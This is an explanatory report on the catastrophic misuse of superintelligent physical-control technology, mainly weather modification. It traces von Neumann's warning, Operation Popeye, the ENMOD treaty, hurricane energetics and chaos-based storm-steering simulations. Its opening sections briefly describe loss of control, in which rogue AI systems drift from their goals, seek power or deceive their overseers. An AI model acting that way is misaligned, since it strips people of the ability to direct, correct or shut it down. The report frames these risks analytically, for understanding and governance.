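# Catastrophic misuse of superintelligent technology: weather, matter and other powers of physical control

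## What the worry is, and the terms used to state it

Catastrophic misuse of superintelligent technology is the deliberate use, for mass destruction, of powers that an artificial intelligence (AI) far beyond human ability would give people. These are physical powers, such as control over weather, climate, the paths of asteroids, the assembly of molecules and the running of industrial plant. A system that can bring rain to a dry province can also flood the province next door, and the ability to arrange matter into medicines can be used to make weapons. People can die even if the AI works as its makers intended, because someone may choose to use it to kill.

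### Terms

*Misuse* is harm that a person, group or state causes on purpose with a technology. It is hard to rule out in advance because so much technology is *dual-use*, meaning that the same tool or finding can serve beneficial and harmful ends. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) gives an example from chemistry. In 2022, researchers reversed the aim of an AI system that designed harmless drug molecules, and within six hours the same system had generated 40,000 candidate chemical warfare agents. Someone would still have to make these chemicals before they could harm anyone.

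*Superintelligence* means an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, including science and engineering. Nobody has built one. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has described something close to it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Fortune* that he compared powerful AI to a "country of geniuses in a data center" and warned that it might be the most serious threat to national security in a century. *Physical control* means the power to change the material world at scale. This is a further step, because intelligence alone would not give such a system mines, ships or power stations.

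In this report, *catastrophe* means mass death or damage that falls short of killing everyone, and *extinction* means the death of every human being. The threshold for catastrophe is a matter of choice. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, gives several million deaths, or severe disruption of the global social and political order, as examples. Many writers also speak of existential risk, which is broader than extinction. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, include a permanent dystopia. Nuclear war illustrates the difference between catastrophe and extinction. Baum (2014), in *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies*, writes that radiation from a war with hundreds or thousands of weapons would not kill everyone, but that smoke from burning cities could cool the climate and threaten millions or even billions with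 famine. Extinction is his worst case, and it takes more argument to establish than the famine does.

### Accident and loss of control

People can also destroy a great deal without meaning to. The best-known example comes from the Manhattan Project, the American wartime effort to build an atomic bomb, where some of the physicists asked whether the first test, code-named Trinity, might set the atmosphere on fire through a chain reaction. The bomb would heat the air around it until nitrogen nuclei fused and released energy. If that energy heated the neighbouring air faster than heat escaped, the burning would spread until no air was left.

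The physicist Emil Konopinski showed that the bomb could not ignite the atmosphere, according to *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021), a history of the Trinity test, though Enrico Fermi was still taking joking bets on the end of the world hours before the test. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the reason from a 1946 report by three of the project's scientists, who found that at any temperature the hot air loses more energy as radiation than the reactions supply. Baum notes that the report's last line calls further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and the experimental basis thin. The three scientists did not estimate the probability of the disaster. A number that the novelist Pearl Buck attributed to the physicist Arthur Compton circulated later, but according to *A critical look at risk assessments for global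 catastrophes*, it is hard to see how any meaningful calculation could have produced it.

If the first atomic test had ignited the atmosphere and killed everyone, it would have been an accident, because nobody intended that result. The bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki the following month did what their makers built them to do. The two cases differ in intent, which also determines what kind of precaution is worth taking. A better calculation could settle whether a bomb would ignite the atmosphere, but not what a government would do with a bomb that works. Against deliberate harm, Chin lists checks on who the customers are, detection of malicious use and stronger security. Against unintended harm, Chin lists clearer accountability and the study of why systems fail.

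In loss of control, by contrast, the danger comes from the AI system itself. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which defines loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. In 2023 Hendrycks and colleagues sorted catastrophic AI risks into four categories by cause. Malicious use is the intentional category. The AI race is structural, because competition pushes companies and states to deploy unsafe systems or to cede decisions to them. Organisational risks are accidental and include the leak of a dangerous model from a careless laboratory. Loss of control belongs to the fourth category, rogue AIs, where the cause is internal because the systems themselves drift from their goals, seek power or deceive the people in charge of them.

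Later classifications kept misuse as a category but changed the others. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) divides risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides them into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and counts loss of control as a malfunction. Misuse and loss of control can overlap. Hendrycks and colleagues classify the deliberate release of uncontrolled AI agents as malicious use, although it would also lead to loss of control.

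Another reason to distinguish misuse from loss of control is that a remedy for loss of control may make misuse worse. Alignment research tries to build systems that pursue the goals people give them, and some people have terrible goals. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, consider both dangers severe. They argue that aligned artificial general intelligence, meaning AI agents of broad ability that share our aims, would still create a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse, and that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase that risk. They do not think the conflict is unavoidable in principle, and they recommend reducing the misuse risk through robustness, methods for controlling AI systems and especially good governance.

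### Von Neumann's warning of 1955

The worry about physical control predates any serious prospect of superintelligence. John von Neumann, a mathematician and member of the US Atomic Energy Commission, set out most of this worry in *Can We Survive Technology?*, an essay that *Fortune* published in June 1955. According to the magazine's note on him, a computer of his had played a key role in building the hydrogen bomb and had also advanced the understanding of weather in ways that might help with climate control.

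He began by arguing that the industrial revolution had brought more energy, more control and faster communication, but had not made people react or decide any faster. Governments and firms therefore did larger things in the same time, over more of the globe. From the mid-eighteenth century to the early twentieth, expanding into more territory and forming larger political units relieved the resulting tensions. By 1955, he thought, the effects of technology had grown to the size of the Earth, and the room for expansion was running out. He saw this first in war, where by 1940 even the larger countries of continental Western Europe were too small as military units. He expected that existing nations would soon be as unstable in war as a country the size of Manhattan would have been against the weapons of 1900. He attributed the crisis to the relationship between technology, geography and political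 organisation, and explicitly not to accidents or human error.

Climate control was his chief example of what might come after nuclear weapons. He reasoned that nobody can change how much energy the Sun sends, but the climate depends on the fraction that the Earth keeps, and small influences can shift that fraction. He estimated that carbon dioxide from industry might already have warmed the world by about one degree Fahrenheit. Dust from the 1883 eruption of Krakatoa stayed in the stratosphere for about three years; had it stayed for fifteen, he calculated, it might have cooled the world by six degrees. The last ice age was only fifteen degrees colder than his own time. He thought that changing how the great ice fields reflect and radiate energy would cost roughly as much as building the railways had. The main difficulty was predicting in detail what an intervention would do, and he believed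 that science was close to overcoming it.

He expected this power to set nations at odds even where nobody meant harm. Because the atmosphere circulates around the whole globe, measures in the Arctic might control the weather of temperate countries, and measures in one temperate region might disrupt another a quarter of the way round the Earth. It was far from obvious which regions would gain and which would lose. No government could change its own climate without affecting its neighbours'. This would tie the affairs of nations together more thoroughly than the threat of nuclear war had done, while separate and rival states still made the decisions. He also foresaw hostile use, because the insights behind the most constructive schemes could be applied to "forms of climatic warfare as yet unimagined", and he wrote that people would exploit such things once they became possible.

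One proposal is to ban the dangerous techniques and keep the rest. Von Neumann called this a pseudosolution because useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that "it is never possible to separate the lions from the lambs". As evidence, he noted that governments had tried to keep classified science apart from open science and had succeeded for perhaps half a decade at a time. A ban would have to be permanent, and it would have to be worldwide because anyone who broke it would gain a military advantage. An authority strong enough to enforce it could exist only if nations had already settled the quarrels that made the ban necessary. He also doubted that an industrial civilisation would accept limits on invention until the disasters had already happened. He thought abolishing war would be a better solution, but had little confidence in it. In his view, that left "a long sequence of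 small, correct decisions".

Von Neumann wrote in the essay that energy might be free within a few decades and that intervention in the climate would probably arrive on a similar schedule. He was wrong about energy and at least far too early about the climate. His doubts about restraint were partly tested when the United States used rainmaking as a weapon in the Vietnam War and a treaty against environmental warfare followed. His argument about lions and lambs is strongest for knowledge, which anybody can copy and no government can recall once it is published. It is weaker for equipment, because a government can count reactors, watch a fleet of aircraft or refuse to sell a machine. Much of the modern argument depends on how far superintelligence would reduce the need for such equipment in exercising dangerous powers.

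### Five questions

A worry this broad can be raised about almost any imaginable machine. A *threat model* makes it specific by setting out the chain that leads from an actor, through a capability and a series of steps, to a harm. Asking five questions about that chain reveals its weak links.

The first question to ask is whether physics allows it, because a firm no makes the other questions unnecessary. The scare over the burning atmosphere ended at this question. If hot air loses energy faster than fusion supplies it, nobody can make the atmosphere burn, however rich or malicious they are, and neither could an AI system far cleverer than Konopinski.

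If physics allows a given kind of physical control, greater intelligence may help a great deal in achieving it when the obstacle is ignorance. Von Neumann, for example, thought the main difficulty in climate control was prediction, which is intellectual work. Greater intelligence would help less with a shortage of fuel or the time a process takes. The useful measure of this help is *uplift*, the increase in an actor's chance of success from using an AI system, compared with using the tools already available.

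Energy and industry also matter, because turning a design into an object takes materials, power and somewhere to build it. An investment on the scale of a railway system is within reach of a rich state but far beyond a small sect. A superintelligent system might find cheaper designs, and might in time run the factories too, so who has the means to build something can change from one decade to the next. At any given date, though, this is among the easier things to check.

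The number of actors who could get the power matters because deterrence works best among a few. Two governments can watch and threaten each other, but with thousands of holders the outcome may depend on the worst of them. Hendrycks and colleagues recall Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with poison in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring 5,800, to bring about the end of the world. The cult had the motive for extinction, but its means fell well short of catastrophe. For engineered pandemics, Hendrycks and colleagues cite an estimate that 30,000 people already have the talent, training and access to create new pathogens, and they take the risk to be proportional to that number. This is too simple, since very few people with the skill have the wish, and those who gain it through AI may be quite unlike those who gained it through years of study. Still, the link between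 numbers and risk explains why powers that many people could get cause more alarm than grander ones. The same concern also drives the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that some inventions would devastate civilisation by default.

The last question is whether anyone could notice the attempt and stop it, which depends on speed as much as on secrecy. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that the attacker has the advantage in bioterrorism, citing the omicron variant of COVID-19, which reached a quarter of Americans and half of Europeans within 100 days of its detection. Von Neumann feared the same of nuclear weapons, where even a minor invention might decide a war before anyone could devise a countermeasure. The *offence–defence balance* is the usual term for how hard it is to attack with a technology compared with defending against it.

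### Where AI stands in late 2026

AI systems now do much software work and a growing share of research, some of it with little human help, but nobody has demonstrated one that controls weather or matter at scale. Researchers are concerned with other kinds of misuse. The chapter on malicious use in *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers crime and AI-generated content, influence and manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical risks. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) lists misuse and crime among the risks already evident in both model capabilities and actual incidents. It also reports a warning from an international group of experts that better AI is reducing the expertise needed for biological misuse. Developers consider similar risks when they set capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which they call for stronger safeguards. Chin finds that their shared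 concerns are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, advanced cyberattacks and advanced autonomous behaviour.

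## Rainmaking in the Vietnam War and the treaty against environmental warfare

From 1967 to 1972 the United States seeded clouds over Southeast Asia to muddy the enemy's roads. The program, usually called Operation Popeye after one of its code names, is the only well-documented use of weather modification as a weapon. The fullest account is the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Weather Modification* (1974), which includes the transcript of a top-secret hearing on 20 March 1974. The transcript was released two months later. At the hearing, Defense Department officials briefed Claiborne Pell, a Rhode Island senator who wanted a treaty against weather weapons.

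### Rain over the Ho Chi Minh Trail

North Vietnam sent troops and supplies south through Laos along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, a network of mostly unimproved roads. The southwest monsoon soaked these roads every year until trucks could hardly use them, and they dried out in autumn. The planners wanted to make the wet season last longer, but did not aim for more total rain than a heavy monsoon would bring. They hoped to soften road surfaces, cause landslides, wash out river crossings and keep the ground saturated for longer than usual.

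Seeding works only on existing clouds. In a tall cloud, some drops stay liquid even below freezing, and seeding particles make them freeze. Freezing releases heat, so the air in the cloud rises faster and draws in more moist air from below. The cloud swells, then collapses in a shower. Lieutenant Colonel Ed Soyster, who gave the briefing, said the effect usually lasted about half an hour, but under nearly perfect conditions it might last six hours and cover an area 20 miles across. He also said the method could add much rain only where heavy rain fell naturally.

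In a trial in Laos in October 1966, the team seeded clouds 56 times, and more than 85 per cent of the clouds reacted as it had hoped. According to The VVA Veteran, a magazine for Vietnam veterans, the State Department gave only provisional approval, on condition that the project would end if it became legally or politically controversial. The Pentagon saw these conditions as an attempt to end the project. The military go-ahead came on 25 February 1967, and operational flights began on 20 March.

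Crews flew from Thailand in at most five aircraft, a mix of weather planes and reconnaissance jets that also had other duties. By the last mission, on 5 July 1972, they had flown 2,602 sorties and dropped 47,409 seeding cartridges. They flew the most sorties in 1968, with 734. In 1971 they flew fewer than half as many but dropped 11,288 cartridges, more than in any other year. Most of the seeding was over Laos. The crews also worked over parts of North Vietnam until November 1968. Their area of operations included a small part of South Vietnam from September 1967 and part of north-eastern Cambodia in 1972. The operation cost about $3.6 million a year.

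The Central Intelligence Agency also experimented with rainmaking and, on a small scale, with "mud-making", according to *Weather Modification in Southeast Asia*, a short internal note it released in 2017. In one case a road slid into a valley.

### Whether the seeding worked

The Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that seeding had raised rainfall in limited areas by up to 30 per cent over what forecasters would have expected. There were too few weather stations on the ground to measure the increase, so analysts worked it out from the number of cartridges dropped and the physical state of the air. The estimate therefore depends on assumptions about how well seeding works, which makes it weak evidence that seeding worked.

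Soyster offered June 1971 as an illustration. At the beginning of April that year, sensors in eastern Laos picked up more than 9,000 enemy supply movements a week, and by the end of June fewer than 900. But the monsoon arrives between those dates every year. Two of the sharpest weekly declines came in June, one in the week the crews seeded most and the other while a typhoon drenched the area. The crews judged 1,275 of that month's 1,391 cartridges successful, but they had picked clouds that were already growing, and many of those would have rained anyway. Reconnaissance confirmed significant water damage on 46 of the 329 stretches of road that analysts counted as influenced.

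The Pentagon claimed little more than this. Soyster called the results "certainly limited and unverifiable", and said that rainfall varied from year to year by more than the crews could add. The military kept the programme going because it seemed to help and cost little. Pell remarked that an elephant had laboured and brought forth a mouse, and the officials largely agreed. Popeye is therefore better evidence of what governments are willing to try than of what the technique could do. Von Neumann had predicted in 1955 that people would exploit control of the weather once it became possible, and the United States tried to do so before it could tell whether its methods worked.

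### Secrecy and exposure

About 1,400 people were cleared to know of the programme at some point. The crews of the weather aircraft logged their missions as ordinary weather reconnaissance and did send weather reports through the normal channels, but they reported the seeding through a separate one. The Thai government, whose airfields the aircraft used, did not know about the programme. The Laotian government had agreed to attacks on the trail, and the Pentagon treated rainmaking as one of these. Even Dennis Doolin, the Defense Department official responsible for the region, was not cleared. He learned of the operation from a newspaper, asked whether it was taking rain from Thai rice fields, and was told that it was not and that he should leave the matter alone.

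Jack Anderson wrote the newspaper column. Weather Modification History's *Operation Popeye, Motorpool, Intermediary, Compatriot* dates his first report to March 1971. The Pentagon Papers, the leaked official history of the war, contained more evidence. The Texas Observer (1972) quoted an entry from March 1967 that listed "Operation Pop Eye" among the operations in Laos. Officials changed the code names as they became public. On 18 April 1972 Melvin Laird, then Secretary of Defense, told senators that the United States had never seeded clouds over North Vietnam. Science for the People's *Weather Modification and War* points out that nobody asked him about neighbouring countries, where seeding could still affect the rain in a country as small as North Vietnam. His answer was also false. In January 1974 he wrote to the committee that he had just learned of seeding flights over North Vietnam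 in 1967 and 1968, and expressed regret. The Pentagon at first insisted that his letter remain secret.

### From Pell's resolution to the treaty

In July 1973 the Senate voted by a large majority for Pell's resolution urging the government to seek a treaty. His draft treaty would have banned any environmental or geophysical modification as a weapon of war, however small, and any research for that purpose.

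Howard Taubenfeld, a law professor who testified in January 1974, thought this draft was both too broad and too narrow. If an army may lawfully blow up a soldier on the battlefield, he said, it is hard to see why it may not muddy the road that takes him there. He also doubted that anyone could separate military research from civilian research, since studies of clouds serve both. He worried more that a country might improve its own climate in peacetime at its neighbours' expense, as von Neumann had feared, which a ban on weapons would not prevent. He wanted every country that stood to suffer to have a say beforehand. He expected that large-scale weather control, once discovered, would soon be cheap and available to small countries as well as large ones. Small-scale seeding already was. When drought-stricken African states asked for help, American officials told them to hire a commercial contractor.

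The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in July 1974 to discuss environmental warfare and submitted identical draft treaties in August 1975. According to *Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Other Hostile Use*, a history by the UN's disarmament office, the General Assembly approved the revised text in December 1976 by 96 votes to 8, with 30 abstentions. The treaty, known as ENMOD, opened for signature in May 1977 and came into force on 5 October 1978, when Laos became the twentieth country to ratify it. It now has 78 parties, including the United States, Russia and China.

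### What ENMOD forbids

Under Article I of the United Nations' *Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Other Hostile Use* (1978), each party promises not to make military or other hostile use of environmental modification techniques that have "widespread, long-lasting or severe effects" to destroy, damage or injure another party. It also promises not to help or encourage anyone else to do so. The treaty does not protect countries that have not joined. Article II defines the techniques as those that change outer space or the Earth, including its living things, rock, water and air, "through the deliberate manipulation of natural processes".

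The threshold in Article I is the main difference from Pell's draft, and the negotiators recorded what they meant by it in a set of Understandings outside the treaty text. The United Nations' *Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Other Hostile Use* (1987), the treaty-series entry for Argentina's accession, reprints them:

- *Widespread* means covering an area on the scale of several hundred square kilometres.
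- *Long-lasting* means lasting for months, or about a season.
- *Severe* means causing serious or significant disruption or harm to human life, to natural and economic resources, or to other assets.

Under ENMOD, any one of the three is enough. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, uses similar words but requires all three, and its drafters took "long-term" to mean a decade or more. However, the protocol also covers damage that an army expects to cause but does not intend. An army that wrecks a forest while shelling a base has not broken ENMOD, since it was not trying to change the environment.

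The Understandings also list what such techniques might produce: earthquakes, tsunamis, an upset in the ecological balance of a region, and changes in weather (including clouds, rain, cyclones and tornadoes), climate, ocean currents, the ozone layer and the ionosphere, the electrically charged upper atmosphere. The negotiators agreed that any of these, if a state caused it for hostile purposes, could reasonably be expected to cross the threshold. The list is open, so an effect that nobody had thought of in 1976 could still count.

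Popeye would probably have breached this treaty, mainly because the Understandings treat hostile changes in the weather as over the threshold. Its purpose was hostile, and it altered clouds and rain. A single patch of seeded sky 20 miles across covers roughly 800 square kilometres, which is enough to be widespread, and the planners meant the effects on the ground to outlast the normal season. But the Pentagon could not show that the operation had caused any particular damage, and a government in its position could have argued that a little extra rain in a rainy country falls short of destruction, damage or injury. Clearing fog from one airfield for a few hours would probably be lawful, as Taubenfeld had wanted.

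Article III protects peaceful uses and commits the parties to exchange information about them. A country may therefore seed clouds for its farmers or study how to weaken storms. Unlike Pell's draft, the treaty does not ban research. The Understandings leave open whether a given peaceful use is lawful under other rules of international law. Taubenfeld's peacetime quarrel would be about that question, which ENMOD does little to resolve.

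### How far the treaty reaches

Most legal scholars have read ENMOD as covering only techniques that trigger a natural force and use it to do the damage, such as creating a hurricane. On this reading, the treaty would not cover the burning of oil wells in the 1991 Gulf War, which harmed the environment but did not turn a natural process into a weapon. Critics have called the treaty toothless because no state has built a hurricane weapon.

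A broader reading relies on the words "any technique" in Article II, which do not require advanced science. On this view, an army could also break the treaty by deliberately changing the environment with fire, poison or explosives, if the effects were large enough. Supporters argue that the list in the Understandings gives examples of outcomes so grave that they would always count, and was never meant to define the techniques. Armies have long had the tools to cause one outcome on the list, an upset in the ecological balance of a region. The parties moved some way toward this reading in 1992. Their second review conference accepted that herbicides could be a prohibited technique if the other conditions were met, according to *1976 Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Hostile Use*, a May 2026 factsheet from the International Committee of the Red Cross.

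The decision on herbicides is the best support for the broader reading because the parties themselves made it, but it does not settle every case. Killing a forest from the air interferes with plant growth, which is a natural process, but it is harder to say the same of digging up a hillside. Under both readings, the treaty applies to storms, droughts and floods made on purpose. If superintelligent systems ever made these possible, the law would already forbid using them against another party to the treaty. The treaty binds only states, but Article IV requires each government to take the measures it considers necessary to prevent violations in territory it controls. Private groups that wanted to misuse the weather would be subject to any national laws that resulted.

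### Enforcement

ENMOD has no inspectors, and the parties do not have to declare their weather programmes. The UN Secretary-General must convene a committee of experts within a month if a country that suspects a breach requests one. Any party may appoint an expert. The committee establishes facts, but its members may not vote on matters of substance, and its summary must include all the views presented, including any claim by the accused country's expert that a flood was natural.

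The country can also complain to the Security Council, which may investigate. All parties must cooperate with an investigation, and must help the victim if the Council finds that a violation has harmed it. But any of the five permanent members can veto Council action, and they include the states with the greatest means to build such weapons.

Interest in the treaty has faded. The parties held review conferences in 1984 and 1992, but attempts to clarify or remove the threshold failed for lack of consensus, according to UNODA. The ICRC says that when the Secretary-General asked the parties in 2013 whether they wanted a third conference, fewer than the required ten said yes.

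### Who made the storm?

Better procedures would not remove the underlying difficulty of attribution, which means showing who or what caused an event. To show that someone caused a storm, an investigator has to know what the weather would have done otherwise. Researchers can test cloud seeding by randomly choosing which of many suitable clouds to seed, then comparing the seeded clouds with the rest. This measures the average effect, but not whether a particular cloud would have rained anyway. For a hurricane, investigators would have no matching unseeded storm to use as a comparison.

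Popeye was close to the best case for attributing rain to cloud seeding. The Pentagon knew the date of every flight and the number of cartridges used, had sensors along the roads, and had strong reasons to want a clear result, but it still could not say how much rain it had made. The North Vietnamese, who had only the rain to go on, would have seen a wet monsoon that ended unusually late. A columnist's sources and a leaked history exposed the programme. Evidence about aircraft, supplies, budgets and crews is still likely to be more useful than evidence from the weather, though an operation that needed far fewer than 1,400 people would leave less of it.

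The same difficulty allows people to blame a natural disaster on an enemy. After Hurricane Helene struck the southeastern United States in September 2024, many people claimed on social media that the government had created or steered it. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a member of Congress from Georgia, wrote that "they" can control the weather. In July 2025 a flash flood in central Texas killed more than a hundred people, and many posts blamed a company that had seeded clouds elsewhere in the state two days earlier. There was no good evidence for either claim. The Pentagon's figures from 1974 count against the second, since even in the best conditions the effect of seeding was gone within six hours.

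Some states have responded to suspicions of this kind with bans. In 2024, some months before Helene, Tennessee banned releasing substances into the air to change the temperature, the weather or the intensity of sunlight. Florida and Louisiana followed in 2025, and after the Texas flood Greene announced a bill for a national ban. These laws are much broader than ENMOD, which protects peaceful uses, and they also cover proposals to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. They are enforceable up to a point, because the authorities can look for aircraft and equipment. Florida, for instance, requires its public airports to report aircraft fitted to release such substances. But farmers and water agencies in those states lose a tool that might bring them a little rain in a drought.

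A ban is unlikely to persuade people who already believe that someone is sending the storms, since they can take the next hurricane as proof that someone broke the ban. Governments can now dismiss such accusations because no one is known to have the ability to control storms. If one country gained that ability, its neighbours would have reason to suspect it after every natural disaster, and an innocent government would find it very hard to prove that it had done nothing.

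## Whether the weather could be steered

Nobody can steer a storm today. In Operation Popeye the United States at most got extra rain out of clouds that were already growing, and the ENMOD convention forbids several things that no state yet knows how to do. A superintelligent system would face the same atmosphere, and might try either to match a storm's energy or to find small changes that the atmosphere would amplify. Better understanding helps much more with the second approach.

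### Overpowering a hurricane

A hurricane is roughly a heat engine. It draws in warm, moist air over a tropical ocean, and the vapour gives off heat as it condenses into cloud and rain. Landsea calculates this heat from the rainfall in *How much energy does a hurricane release?*, a page for NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency. An average hurricane drops 1.5 centimetres of rain a day within 665 kilometres of its centre, or about 21 cubic kilometres of water. Condensing that much water releases 5.2 × 10¹⁹ joules a day, or 600 trillion watts.

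Landsea puts a hurricane's heat release at 200 times the world's electrical generating capacity. PBS's *Hurricane Power* dates the capacity figure to January 1996, and the world has built many power stations since. It now generates roughly 30,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, an average of about 3.4 trillion watts. A hurricane releases heat at about 175 times that rate.

Most of that heat goes into lifting air inside the thunderstorms. About one part in 400 drives the winds, whose power Landsea estimates at 1.5 trillion watts. Cancelling the winds alone would take more than 40 per cent of the world's electricity, delivered over open ocean to a moving target more than 100 kilometres across. This would have to continue for days, because the sea keeps supplying the storm with heat. A government with that much spare power could do harm more easily in other ways.

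### Project Stormfury

From 1962 to 1983, American researchers tried to weaken hurricanes in Project Stormfury. A hurricane's strongest winds blow in the eyewall, a ring of thunderstorms around the calm eye. Aircraft dropped silver iodide into the clouds just outside this ring, and the researchers expected the seeded clouds to grow and compete with the eyewall until it re-formed farther out. Air circling farther from the centre moves more slowly, as a spinning skater does with arms outstretched, so the peak winds would drop. According to NOAA, even a 10 per cent reduction would have been worthwhile, because a hurricane's destructive potential rises steeply with its strongest winds. The power that wind loses to friction grows with the cube of its speed, so a wind 10 per cent slower loses 27 per cent less.

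The crews seeded four hurricanes on eight days. On four of the days the winds fell by 10 to 30 per cent, which the researchers credited to the seeding. On the other four nothing happened, and they blamed faulty seeding or a poor choice of storm. Explaining the failures this way made their theory hard to refute.

According to NOAA, observations of unseeded hurricanes had cast doubt on both the theory and the results of seeding by the mid-1980s. Seeding needs supercooled water, which is still liquid below freezing, but hurricanes contain too little of it and too much natural ice. The researchers also could not distinguish the effects they expected from hurricanes' natural behavior.

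A trial large enough to settle the matter was out of reach. The National Weather Service's *Almost Science Fiction* says it would have taken several hundred experiments, and suitable storms were scarce. The Christian Science Monitor's *The rise and fall of Project Stormfury* quotes the scientists who wrote the project's history in 1985 as recalling that control had "seemed to be physically attainable in the beginning". A cleverer team might have asked sooner what the clouds in a hurricane contain, but it would still have had to fly through some to find out.

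### How small changes grow

The alternative to force relies on chaos, the tendency of some systems to magnify tiny differences even though they follow exact laws. The standard example comes from the meteorologist Edward Lorenz, who in 1963 reduced the motion of a fluid heated from below to three equations:

- dx/dt = σ(y − x)
- dy/dt = x(ρ − z) − y
- dz/dt = xy − βz

The left side of each equation is a rate of change. The variable x is how fast the fluid turns over, and its sign gives the direction. The variable y is the temperature difference between rising and sinking fluid, and z is how far the temperature departs from a steady decrease with height. In the first equation, a temperature difference drives the turning and friction slows it. In the second, the turning maintains the temperature difference, but less effectively as z grows. In the third, the turning increases z and heat conduction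 reduces it. The standard values of the constants are σ = 10, ρ = 28 and β = 8/3.

With these values the fluid never settles down. A plot of x, y and z traces a shape like a butterfly, with one wing for each direction the fluid can turn. The state circles one wing a few times, crosses to the other, and later crosses back, at irregular intervals.

If two copies of the system start a tiny distance d apart, the distance between them after a time t is on average about d × e^(0.906t). It has grown a thousandfold when e^(0.906t) = 1,000, which gives t = 6.91 ÷ 0.906, or about 7.6 time units. By then, a change of 0.001 in x has become a change of about 1. The growth continues until the copies are as far apart as the butterfly is wide, after which knowing where one copy is doesn't help locate the other.

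Small pushes to a chaotic system can grow into large effects, which helps anyone trying to control it, but measurement errors grow in the same way. If the controller's measurement of x is wrong by 0.001, the forecast will be wrong by about 1 after 7.6 units of time. The controller can therefore change the system's future easily but will find it hard to choose that future. Waving an arm, for example, probably alters the world's weather some weeks later, in a way that nobody can foresee.

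### Hoffman's simulated hurricanes

In 2002 Ross Hoffman, a scientist at the American firm Atmospheric and Environmental Research, proposed controlling the world's weather with a series of small, precisely calculated changes. According to Time, the idea came to him in 1977, when he learned of chaos theory as a graduate student. He reasoned that as forecasts improved, smaller and smaller changes would be enough. One way to make these changes would be to collect solar power in orbit and beam it down as microwaves that warm the air.

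In *Using 4D-Var to Move a Simulated Tropical Cyclone in a Mesoscale Model*, Hoffman, Henderson and Leidner tested the calculation on Iniki, a hurricane that killed six people in Hawaii in 1992. They adapted a technique that forecasters use to find the smallest correction to their estimate of the present weather that makes a computer model agree with the observations. They replaced the observations with the outcome they wanted, a storm about 100 kilometres farther west after six hours, and searched for the smallest change in the starting conditions that would produce it. The search succeeded in both test cases, and in one of them the strongest winds stayed offshore. In the other, the model had simulated the track poorly even without any change.

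The simulated changes were mostly small, but making them in the real atmosphere would take a lot of energy. Scientific American's *Can Hurricanes Be Controlled?* quotes Hoffman as saying that most of the temperature adjustments were tenths of a degree, though one reached nearly two degrees Celsius. Winds changed by two or three miles an hour, and in a few places by as much as 20. A block of air 100 kilometres square and one kilometre deep weighs about ten billion tonnes, and warming it by half a degree takes around 5 × 10¹⁵ joules. A single orbital power station of the size Hoffman's group had in mind, six gigawatts, would need nearly ten days to supply that much heat even if the block absorbed all of it, whereas the simulations made the changes instantly.

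In a second set of experiments, described in *Controlling the Evolution of a Simulated Hurricane Through Optimal Perturbations*, Hoffman, Grassotti and colleagues tried to reduce damage. They gave every point on the map a property value and assumed that damage begins at a wind speed of 25 metres a second and becomes total at 90. They then searched for the temperature change that would best limit the combined cost of the damage and the intervention. In the Iniki simulation, this brought the winds near or below 25 metres a second only at the six-hour mark, when they counted the damage, and the winds strengthened quickly afterwards. For Hurricane Andrew, which struck Florida in the same year, they counted damage over two hours. The simulated storm weakened during that time, but by the eighth hour damaging winds were spreading inland. They concluded that a single change wears off, so a controller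 would have to keep making new ones.

They also tested the changes calculated for Andrew in a version of the model with more realistic physics and a grid three times as fine, and the winds responded in much the same way. This is encouraging, but the real atmosphere differs from any model more than two versions of one model differ from each other. They called the energy required "enormous". Their best reason for hope was that halving the grid spacing more than halved that energy, since a finer grid allows more precise changes. They thought control would become much more believable if the trend continued down to grids finer than a kilometre. But the trend rested on preliminary experiments, and *A 4D-Var study on the potential of weather control*, a later paper by much the same team (Henderson, Grassotti and colleagues), again found that the energy required was large.

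### Control with imperfect knowledge

Hoffman's group knew exactly what its storms would do without interference, because it had simulated them. Someone trying to steer a real storm would have only incomplete and slightly wrong observations. Miyoshi and Sun (2022), in *Control simulation experiment with Lorenz's butterfly attractor*, tested control under this limitation. One run of Lorenz's equations represented nature, and a separate program used noisy measurements of that run to try to keep it on one wing of the butterfly-shaped attractor.

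The experiment advanced in steps of 0.01 time units, and one trip around a wing took about 75 steps. Every eight steps, the program combined new measurements with three slightly different forecasts to estimate the current state, with a typical error of 0.32. It then ran the three forecasts further ahead. If any of them crossed to the other wing, the program gave nature a small push at each of the next seven steps, before the next measurement. It calculated the direction of the push by comparing a forecast that crossed with one that did not.

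Miyoshi and Sun ran 40 trials of 8,000 steps for each combination of settings. Pushes in random directions were ineffective. Success was also rare when the forecasts covered less than about two and a half trips around a wing, because the program detected crossings too late. With forecasts of about four trips, it could hold nature on one wing by pushing only y or only z, and each push could be as small as an eighth of the error in its estimate. Stronger pushes did not always work better, because above a certain strength, pushes made after a false alarm did more harm than good.

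The experiment shows that a controller can succeed without knowing the exact state of the system, as long as it keeps measuring and correcting. However, the pushes were not as small as they seem when compared with the measurement error. Under control, the state moved by about 0.5 in a typical step, so a push of 0.05 was a tenth of the system's own motion, and the program could apply it at seven steps out of eight. The equations also have only three variables, while a weather model has many millions, and the program could push all three directly and measured all three in the main experiments.

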